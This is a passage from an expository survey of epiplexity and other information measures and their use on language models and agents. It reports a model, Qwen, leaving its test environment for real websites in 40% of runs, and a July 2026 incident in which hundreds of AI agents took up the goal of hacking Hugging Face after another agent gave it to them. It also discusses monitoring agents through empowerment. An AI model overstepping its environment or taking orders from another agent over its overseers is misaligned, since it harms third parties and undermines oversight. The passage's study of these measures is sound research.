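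To measure what the observer learns, Finzi and colleagues put a time limit on the two-part code, which states a model and then the data. A model is now a program P that can do two things within T steps. It can calculate the probability of any given string, and it can produce random strings with those probabilities. Let |P| be the program's length in bits, and let P* be the program that minimises

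|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program, and the time-bounded entropy is the average surprisal that remains:

S_T(X) = |P\*| and H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P\*(X) ]

The name "epiplexity" comes from "epistemic complexity". For data of n bits, the sum of the two quantities is at least the Shannon entropy and at most n plus a constant. The upper bound holds because a short program can treat all strings as equally likely. Allowing more time never increases the sum, but it can move bits from one quantity to the other.

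Finzi and colleagues show that the simplest way to repair sophistication with a time limit fails. Sophistication counts only the structural part of a single string's description. That part could be a general-purpose interpreter with a timer, and the other part could be any fast program for the string. The same short interpreter would work for every string, so no string would have much sophistication. Epiplexity avoids this because its second part is a surprisal, which cannot contain a program.

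Both measures apply to random sources, so each of the four sequences of a million bits needs a source. The table is for an observer with enough time to calculate the digits of π but far too little to try every seed.

| Source | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always emits zeros | 0 bits | Length of a very short program |
| Calculates π | 0 bits | Length of a short program for π |
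| Pseudorandom generator with a random 128-bit seed | Almost 1,000,000 bits | Length of a very short program |
| Fair coin | About 1,000,000 bits | Length of a very short program |

All four have low epiplexity, which fits the intuition that there is little to learn from any of them. The older measures treat only the pseudorandom source differently, giving it a low value because a short program can produce its output from a seed. But that program does not qualify as a model, because calculating the probability of a given sequence would require finding which seeds produce it.

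The proof that no other fast model does much better is short. Suppose a model gives a sequence a surprisal at least 20 bits below a million. Probabilities sum to 1, so the model can do this for at most one in 2^20 of all sequences, or about one in a million. If it did so more often for the generator's output, it would provide a fast test that separates the output from coin tosses. A secure generator passes every such test, except for a tiny advantage ε. Applying this argument to every possible saving gives

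H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. With a million digits and an advantage of one in a billion, nε is only 0.001 bits. The theorem concerns observers limited to polynomial time, meaning that their number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the data.

The result depends on the seed being random. If the source always used the same seed, a program could contain those 128 bits and predict every digit. The time-bounded entropy would be zero and the epiplexity would be about 128 bits plus the length of the generator, even if nobody could discover the seed. The formal definition limits how long the best program runs, but not how long it takes to find. Finzi and colleagues made the same objection to usable information. Their practical estimates avoid this problem because they count the time spent training a model.

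### Creating information by computation

A pseudorandom generator that expands k random bits into n bits raises the time-bounded entropy by at least

n − k − nε − c

For a 128-bit seed and a million-bit output, this is about 999,872 bits, minus a constant. A deterministic program cannot raise Shannon entropy, and it can raise Kolmogorov complexity by at most about its own length.

The theorem shows an increase in unpredictability. The generator does the reverse of decryption, turning something simple into something the observer cannot distinguish from noise. Its output has almost no epiplexity, so the theorem does not establish that computation can create structure. Finzi and colleagues' evidence for that claim comes from experiments and from examples such as AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training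 method is short, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. An observer with unlimited time could recreate the network from the rules and the method, but a limited observer benefits from having it.

Conversely, a reversible transformation with a short, fast inverse can increase the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by at most about the length of the inverse, provided that the time limit allows for running it. Finzi and colleagues conclude that people who generate synthetic training data should use transformations that are hard to undo. Such transformations are necessary for creating much information of either kind, but encryption is also hard to undo, and it creates only noise.

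### Why the order of the data matters

The total information an observer gets from X and Y, measured by Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, does not depend on which is learned first. This property is called the symmetry of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order can matter for time-bounded entropy.

Let X be a random string of n bits and let Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that matches each n-bit string with a different n-bit string. If X comes first, it costs n bits and Y then costs almost nothing, because the observer can calculate it. If Y comes first, it also costs n bits, since it is just as random as X. But the observer still cannot work out X. If a fast model gave the correct X an average probability of one in a million, drawing samples from the model would reverse f once in a million attempts. For long enough strings, a one-way function does not allow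 even that, so X costs at least another 20 bits. In general, for any constant c,

H(X|Y) + H(Y) > H(Y|X) + H(X) + c log₂ n

once n is large enough, where H is the time-bounded entropy for polynomial time.

This theorem and the one about generators both assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, so it is reasonable. The theorem about order concerns only the unpredictable part, and Finzi and colleagues have not proved a corresponding result for epiplexity.

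### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models. The data consist of tokens, which can be characters, pixels or other units. Training a network with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, and using it to predict data takes about 2N, and the time limit covers both. They look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest two-part code within this limit.

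The number of bits needed to store every parameter would greatly overstate how much a large network has learned from a small dataset. Both methods instead describe the training process that produced the network.

The first method measures an area under the loss curve, the graph of a network's average surprisal during training. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each batch of data using the current network, and both then train on that batch. At the end, the receiver has all the training data and a trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the same data with the final network, estimates how many of those bits describe the network. This difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, if the number of bits needed to encode a batch falls steadily from 3,000 to 2,000 over 10,000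 batches, the area is 5 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple patterns, because it falls almost at once.

This calculation is a rough guide for two reasons. It subtracts one upper bound on a Kolmogorov complexity from another, so the result can be too high or too low. It also relies on the symmetry of information to infer that a program of the estimated length exists. That argument requires unlimited computing time, so the program might not finish within the limit.

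The second method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher. The teacher is usually a series of saved copies of a network that is learning from the real data. The receiver doesn't need any particular examples, only examples typical of the teacher, and this makes them much cheaper to send. Suppose the teacher gives the next digit a 90% chance of being 1 while the student gives it 50%. Sending a digit drawn from the teacher then costs about 0.53 bits instead of 1, apart from a small overhead for each batch. If the student already agrees with the teacher, sending an example costs almost nothing. The total cost is approximately

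Σ D(teacher‖student)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the sum runs over all training steps. The receiver repeats the student's training and obtains exactly the same network. This method is rigorous because it gives an actual program for the student, with a known length and running time.

Teacher–student coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Epiplexity estimates from the area under the curve were typically several times higher than those from teacher–student coding, but the two methods agreed well on which datasets had more epiplexity, particularly among datasets of the same kind. Finzi and colleagues recommend the area method for rough comparisons.

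Even the rigorous method gives an upper limit only on the length of the shortest two-part code, not on epiplexity itself, because the best program could divide that code differently. A program very unlike a transformer might have a much shorter model part, or a longer one that predicts better.

### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells from the row 48 steps earlier. They compared three rules, using test sets of 100 million tokens and teacher–student coding.

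Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the pattern has moved 48 cells to the right. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Rule 54 is the same except that the cell and its left neighbour swap roles.

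| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not improve | Close to the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps improving slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules are deterministic and take only eight bits to specify. Given the starting row, the later row has zero Shannon entropy and tiny Kolmogorov complexity. The differences in the table come from what the networks can do within the time limit. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, which a network can learn without calculating every step. The Rule 54 result is the clearest evidence that a simple computation can create patterns for a limited observer to learn.

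Another experiment shows that this structure can disappear when the observer has more time. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that also output every fourth row along the way. At lower computing budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter code, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, outputting the intermediate rows gave the shorter code, and both the total code length and the epiplexity fell abruptly. With enough time, the network could probably apply the simple rule repeatedly and no longer needed to model the travelling patterns.

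A model may also need methods that the program generating the data never used. In a further experiment, a program chose random probabilities for moving between eight symbols and used them to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The network saw the sequence and a table of the probabilities in which none, some or all were hidden. It could look up the visible probabilities but had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence, which the generating program never did. Epiplexity was highest when only some were hidden, because the network then had to learn both methods.

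### Chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order on chess games from Lichess. They wrote each game either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. Playing through the moves gives the position, but working back from the position to the moves is much harder. They trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion single-character tokens.

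The order made no difference when the networks had little compute. When they had more, the games that began with the final position had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, meaning that the networks predicted these games less well but learned more from them.

Finzi and colleagues tested whether the extra structure was useful for two new tasks by further training two networks, one from each order, on 50,000 examples. Each network had 10 million parameters. The two networks solved difficult chess puzzles equally well, but the one trained on the positions-first order was much better at sorting positions into nine classes according to which side was winning and by how much.

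This result fits the idea that epiplexity helps with new tasks, but the layout of the training data could explain it more simply. In the sorting task, the network receives a position and then writes the answer. The position-first network had trained on games with this layout, while the other network had only seen positions at the end. The puzzles consist of move sequences, so they give the position-first network no such advantage. An experiment that changed epiplexity without changing the layout would be better evidence.

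### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using teacher–student coding and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random, because the exact brightness of each pixel is hard to predict.

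They then estimated values for much larger datasets from published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. In the limit of very large networks, the area method gives

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

Here D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and D₀ and β are constants that determine how quickly the loss falls with more data. For text, these constants are about 1.49 billion and 0.285. A trillion tokens of text therefore have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, which is about 3% of the total information. The same calculation gives about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of raw 32-by-32-pixel images. Converting the images into a smaller vocabulary of visual patterns first raises this to about 14 billion bits.

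Finzi and colleagues suggest that this ranking helps explain why networks trained on text can be adapted to so many tasks, including controlling robots and proving theorems, while training on images has a narrower effect. The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Text also differs from images in subject matter, since people write about robots and theorems. The comparison did not test the three kinds of network on new tasks. A token also represents a different amount of material in each kind of data. In the smaller experiment, 5 billion image tokens represent about 4.9 million pictures.

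A comparison within text avoids most of these differences. Yiding Jiang and colleagues had developed Adaptive Data Optimization, a method of choosing training data that favours sources on which the loss is falling quickly. They had tested it on language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens. Models trained on the selected data did better on a set of seven tasks than models trained with standard sampling, and they also predicted two other collections of text better. Finzi and colleagues calculated that the selected data also had higher epiplexity. The higher estimate is not surprising, because the method favours sources with a rapidly falling loss, which is close to what the area estimate measures. The improvement on new tasks is more informative, though it comes from one selection method.

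### How much structure the theory guarantees

These experiments suggest that ordinary data contain billions of bits of structure, but Finzi and colleagues can prove only a much weaker result. If one-way functions exist, there are random sources of n bits whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, the logarithm is about 20. Changing the reference machine could easily make a larger difference, so this guarantee means little for data of that length.

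The proof uses a family of functions with secret keys, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Each source in the family emits a random input followed by the function's output for one fixed key. A program that contains the key can predict the output exactly, while a program without it can predict almost nothing. Any short program can succeed for only a tiny fraction of the keys. There are few short programs, so there is a key for which they all fail, and the best program for that source must be longer.

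The bound is logarithmic because the standard assumption is only that the fraction of keys is smaller than any inverse power of the key's length. If the fraction were exponentially small, as cryptographers often assume for particular functions, the same argument would give an epiplexity proportional to n. But this would not settle whether epiplexity measures structure in the ordinary sense, because the extra length of the best program in this proof would come from storing a secret key, which could be a record of coin tosses that no limited observer could discover from the data. The travelling patterns of rule 54 are a much better example of something to learn, but the evidence in that case is experimental.

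The estimates also depend on the observer's architecture and training. In the second experiment with rule 54, allowing networks to write down intermediate rows completely changed the result above a certain budget. Finzi and colleagues list other sources of error, such as imperfect training settings and the limited number of trained networks to compare. They expect these errors to be too small to change the order of datasets whose estimates differ widely. That seems reasonable for comparisons among transformers, but another kind of learner could still produce a different order. They also accept that an observer with vastly more computing power might find much simpler models of natural data, for instance by simulating the underlying physics.

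### Structure and usefulness

Suppose a row of lights beside the forager changes according to rule 54 and has nothing to do with food. A forager with limited computation could learn a great deal about the lights without getting better at finding food. The food cue has low epiplexity, because "the cue is right 90% of the time" is a short model, but the forager relies on it to survive. Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

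Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, prove a similar point for an approximation of epiplexity that Zhang and Levin introduced earlier in the year. Zhang and Levin wanted a score that was cheap enough to calculate for every batch, so that a network could be trained to increase it. An observer with fixed random features fits a linear map from those features to the network's internal representation. If the map's strengths in different directions are s₁, s₂ and so on, the score is

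½ Σ log₂(1 + η sⱼ²)

where η sets the resolution. For a fixed total of the squared strengths, the score is highest when they are equal. For example, with η = 1 and a total of 6, a single direction scores 1.40 and two equal directions score 2. Vivekananda and colleagues construct two representations with the same score, one of which allows perfect classification by a linear rule while the other allows no better than chance. The score depends on how widely information is spread and ignores which information it is.

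They also trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Showing the observer partly masked images instead of whole ones raised classification accuracy from 3.2% to 7.0%. The representation then used the equivalent of 175 of its 192 directions, and the observer could remove only 19% of the prediction error on new images. With another objective, which rewarded predictability, the representation used only 27 directions and the observer could remove 84% of the error, but accuracy was 3.3%. Each objective had only two runs, and all the accuracies are very low for ImageNet. Longer training could therefore change the ranking. The proof is stronger evidence than the experiment, but it applies to the approximation and not to epiplexity as Finzi and colleagues define it.

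Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) make a different criticism in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. Measures based on how much a system has learned can be calculated only after it has done the learning, but a system that generates its own training data has to decide beforehand which data are worth the computation. The criticism applies to both of Finzi and colleagues' estimates, which need complete training runs.

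Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They track how the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within r steps changes as r increases. Under their assumptions, the chance that this length drops further falls exponentially with the time since the last drop. They found the same trend in three simple models of computation. If it also held for neural networks, a short trial run might be enough to reject data that have stopped yielding structure. But some data yield no structure until a threshold is reached, and a rule based on recent progress could reject them too early.

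Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose reporting how many bits of structure an agent acquires per joule, together with its empowerment per joule. They prefer to measure structure by the mutual information between the agent's internal state and a variable Z that describes its environment. When nobody can specify Z, they recommend using Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity instead.

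Takahashi and Hayashi do not assume that mutual information and epiplexity are equal, and in simple cases they differ greatly. If the forager's cue is equally likely to be reliable or reversed for life, the animal's memory after 100 mornings can hold 1 bit about which it is. The epiplexity of its records is the length of a program that describes how the cue and the food are related, which is many times more than 1 bit. It is larger because it includes what all the possible environments have in common, as well as what distinguishes this one from the others, while mutual information includes only the latter.

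For an agent that reuses its memory, Landauer's principle limits the bits acquired per joule. The limit no longer applies if the agent receives a supply of blank memory and nobody counts the energy used to prepare it. The agent could then, in principle, copy any amount of information about Z while giving off almost no heat. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore regard comparisons between agents as meaningful only if they use the same environment variable and the same rules for counting energy.

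## Applying the measures to trained AI systems (2023–2026)

Language models are easier to measure in bits than most agents because they already give a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress text, with the sender and receiver running the same model. The compressed file is at most about two bits longer than the text's total surprisal, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

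### Language models as compressors

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested this on other kinds of data in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. The image format PNG reached 58.5% and the audio format FLAC 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures don't count the model itself, which the receiver also needs to decompress the data. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so for a gigabyte of photographs PNG gives a far better upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. Chinchilla's result is a good bound only on the conditional complexity of the photographs given the model.

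In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. This result supports using compression to rank pretrained models, especially when benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data. It doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores, because larger models with more training data tend to do better at both.

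### How short a program can adapt a model

A benchmark score also depends on how someone uses the model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much a user has to add to a model before it does a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ|θ) = min { length of P : P, with access to θ, scores at least δ }

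Kolmogorov complexity is the special case with no model, no task input and only one correct output string. The hypothesis in the title is that a model learns almost all its knowledge during pretraining on large amounts of text, and post-training mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge to users.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that contained a prompt, examples for further training, or a small set of extra parameters. They used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples, so text to which it assigned high probability took few bits. The programs were Python scripts, and the code of standard libraries did not count towards their length. The tasks were school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and following instructions in ways that a computer can check. The table gives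 some results for two sizes of Olmo3, an open model.

| Model and task | Pretrained model alone | Length of program | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, mathematics | At most 29.6% | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, mathematics | At most 29.6% | About 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, translation | 22.6 points | 3,992 bits | 34.4 points |

At the shortest lengths, the best programs were generally prompts. The script that unpacks a prompt and runs the model takes 3,704 bits. If the first program in the table consists of this script and a prompt, the prompt takes only about 650 bits, or 82 bytes. A prompt this short probably barely affects how well the model compresses ordinary text, yet it more than doubles the benchmark score. The relation between compression and scores therefore holds only if everyone prompts the models in a comparable way.

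A few thousand bits can also change behaviour a lot. Suppose a controller for the forager already contains the rules "follow the cue" and "go against the cue". One more bit chooses between them and raises the share of mornings with food from 10% to 90%. Short programs are good evidence that the abilities were already in the weights, but they don't show that post-training has little effect on what a model does.

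To find out what post-training adds, Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to networks with random weights and to post-trained models. In mathematics, their best accuracy with Olmo3 7B was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained ones. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its maximum. With post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement, because post-training had already moved most of the necessary information into the weights.

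SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, fits the hypothesis less well. With the best program tried, its pretrained version scored 58.4% in mathematics, and that program was about 50 billion bits long, the size of a complete new set of 16-bit weights. The post-trained version scored 82.8%, so the experiment does not show that post-training only revealed knowledge the model already had. Part of the gain may come from the post-training data, which for both models included the training questions for the mathematics and instruction tests.

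Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to judge whether it is safe to release a model's weights. They would measure C(T_δ) − C(T_δ|θ), the number of bits by which the weights shorten the shortest program for a harmful task. They have no good way to estimate C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program without any model, but an upper bound on C(T_δ|θ) could still serve as a warning. If a 4,000-bit program makes a model good at a dangerous task, that ability is easy to reach, but failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists.

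### Belief states inside transformers

Task complexity does not depend on how a model represents what it knows, but other researchers look for specific information inside the network. According to the theory of predictive states, an optimal predictor must track its belief about the source's hidden state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on hidden Markov models, which are random sources that move between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. They calculated the correct belief after every symbol by Bayes' rule, then used linear regression to try to predict it from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes at each position.

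For one source with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from 64 activations, even when Shai and colleagues fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so having many activations to fit was not enough to produce it.

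Another source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor must remember the first to predict the third. Beliefs can therefore differ even when predictions of the next symbol are the same. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. For distances between next-symbol predictions, R² was only 0.31. The network spread the belief across several layers, and no single layer represented it well.

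In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the regression measures information usable by an observer limited to linear predictors. It does not establish that the network itself uses this information. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted each of six open language models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had not been trained specifically on such sources. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear regression on activations from the last 5,000 positions recovered the beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and source.

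A high R² is weak evidence by itself. Balcells and colleagues found that control sequences, in which each letter depended on at most the previous one, also gave surprisingly high values for three of their four families of sources. For most sources, the genuine sequences gave higher R² values than the controls, and the size of the difference correlated with the theory's predictions.

Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions so that they represented a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this moved the model's prediction towards the one the new belief implied, with an error about as small as the unaltered model's. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. The method resembles the scrambling that Kolchinsky and Wolpert use to define semantic information, with accurate prediction in place of survival. The result is good evidence that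 the models use some of the information in the belief. But every belief includes a prediction of the next letter, and the intervention may have worked only through that prediction. Whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions is unresolved.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences it was not trained on.

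Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while one of eight fixed vectors altered its activations at every token. The vectors formed a ring, and at each token the active vector had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a network with 110 million parameters on the documents alone. From the network's activations, a regression identified the active vector 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process.

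The regression's R² was 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the vector could change to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the fit comes from detecting the vectors' effects on the text, and only about 0.08 from representing the order of the ring. Jerpelea found clearer evidence of that order in the average activations for the eight vectors. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring, but it had no advantage in the control networks.

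In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for naturally occurring beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, by searching for groups of features whose activity could represent a probability distribution over three or more alternatives. In five of 13 candidate groups, the mixture of features predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. But with so few controls, all five passes would fall among the candidates about 29% of the time even if candidates were no more likely to pass than random groups. One of the five, which seems to represent grammatical person, also had the highest score when Levinson altered the activations to steer the text, but its score of 0.42 was not much above the best random group's 0.36.

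### The empowerment of language-model agents

An agent's beliefs do not reveal how much its actions affect its surroundings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure this effect by what they call effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = average over states s of I(A ; S′ | s)

Here A is the agent's next action and S′ is a later state, sampled a random number of steps ahead, with nearer states more likely. The measure uses the agent's actual policy instead of the best possible one, so a deterministic agent scores zero, however capable it is.

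The agents in these experiments had many different goals, which the estimator did not see. A capable agent acts differently for different goals, and its actions lead to different later states. This probably explains much of the connection between effective empowerment and ability, and it means the result depends on the mixture of goals as well as on the agent.

The states in these experiments are pieces of text, and many different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues therefore convert the text into vectors and train two scoring functions to pick out the real later observation from a set that includes observations from other runs. One function uses the current observation and the action, and the other uses only the current observation. The difference between their scores estimates how much information the action adds about the later observation. Song and colleagues could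 calculate the correct values in a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

Removing the instruction to reason in writing before each action lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. Song and colleagues also compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment correlated with reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on three kinds of site but had no clear relation to it on the shopping site. Across all the sites together, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 or less for measures of how varied an agent's actions and pages were.

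Song and colleagues also report cases in which high empowerment did not indicate ability. On a simulated copy of Reddit, the model Qwen left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its runs. It reached many different pages without completing its tasks, so its empowerment was high and its reward low. In a customer-service test, weaker models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages, which gave them higher empowerment than stronger models. Qwen's high empowerment was still useful for monitoring, because it resulted from the model leaving the environment it was supposed to stay in.

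In another experiment, an agent had to find an administrator's username and password on a hidden page before logging in. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for entering valid details and −0.094 bits for entering invalid ones. An action's true empowerment cannot be negative, so the average error for invalid entries was at least 0.094 bits, about a third of the estimate for valid ones. The difference between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. The results are promising for monitoring, but an alarm would have to detect individual actions, which is harder than separating two averages.

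### How much information a sample can prove

Song and colleagues' estimates are small, mostly below one bit. Larger amounts of mutual information are much harder to establish. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that if nothing is known about the source, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information cannot exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples, which is about 20 bits for a million samples.

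A simple example shows why such a limit exists, although it gives a number about twice as large. Suppose two records always agree, and a million samples contain no repeated value. The source might have 2^1,000 equally likely values, and the records would then share 1,000 bits. But a source with only 2^46 equally likely values would also produce a million different samples more than 99% of the time, and its records would share 46 bits. No method can reliably tell these two sources apart from the samples, so none can guarantee much more than 46 bits. Roughly doubling the guarantee would require squaring the number of samples, from a million to a trillion.

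An estimate that relies on assumptions about the source can be higher, but it is only as reliable as those assumptions. Compressors provide upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity but no lower bounds. Song and colleagues' result is not guaranteed to be either kind of bound, because they subtract one approximate score from another.

Anyone who wants to limit an agent's influence needs an upper bound on the information it can convey, and restricting its outputs can provide one. An agent that may only answer yes or no to ten questions can convey at most ten bits, whatever happens inside it. For an agent that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16,600 bits. That limit is too high to offer much protection, since a single bit can be enough to send the forager to the wrong side.

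### What a measure of goals and beliefs must deliver

An agent can have a lot of influence without pursuing a goal. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, asks for definitions of goals and beliefs that would let researchers measure them in an AI system or establish that it has none. Agency seems to increase from a thermostat to a chess engine to a human, and a definition should identify what increases. Researchers often measure the length of the tasks that a system completes about half the time, but this does not reveal what the system is trying to do.

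The definition also has to separate goals from beliefs. Levine gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. If its map marks a motorway as the destination, it will set the pizza down in traffic even though its goal is harmless. Levine compares two formal descriptions of such agents. The first is the utility maximiser. The second is active inference, which represents a goal as a probability distribution g over the observations x that the agent would like to receive. At each step, the agent tries to minimise

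E[log₂ 1/g(x)] − I(Z;X)

where X is the next observation and Z is the hidden state of the world. The first term is Wentworth's expected description length, with g as the model. The second gives the agent a reason to seek information even when that information is not immediately useful. A utility maximiser also seeks information, but only if its plans show that the information will help, and exact planning usually takes too much computation.

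Neither description solves Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that different goals can explain the same behaviour. Testing an agent under changed conditions at least reveals more about its beliefs. If someone connects a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will keep cooling the room it is supposed to warm. An agent that still kept the room warm would need information about which device was connected. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can use changes like this to recover a causal model from an agent's choices. But their theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and can ask any number of questions and get exact answers.

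Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments are needed when the answers are noisy. The number could be large even in a small environment. Recovering the world model in Richens and colleagues' simulation takes about 14,000 exact answers. If the agent chose at random with fixed probabilities, measuring the probability behind each answer to within five percentage points would take about 400 trials, or about 5.6 million trials in total.

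Real incidents show that these measures also need to detect goals that no human gave the system. Levine describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent gave them that goal. The investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in ordinary language. Maximum entropy goal-directedness might one day provide an independent check, but so far it has been tested only in small simulations, so using it to detect unknown goals in deployed systems remains a proposal.

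### Comparing training data

These measures are more practical for comparing training data, because the comparison requires only a reliable ranking and the researcher controls the training. Epiplexity already ranks datasets fairly consistently for transformers, but the evidence that higher epiplexity leads to better performance on new tasks is weak. Task complexity could test this more directly. A researcher could train identical networks on two datasets, then compare the lengths of the shortest programs found that bring each network to, say, 70% accuracy on several new tasks. If the dataset with higher epiplexity consistently led to shorter programs, this would be good evidence that the extra structure was useful. Both networks would need the same search methods and computing budget, because the result would depend on how thoroughly the researcher searched for programs.
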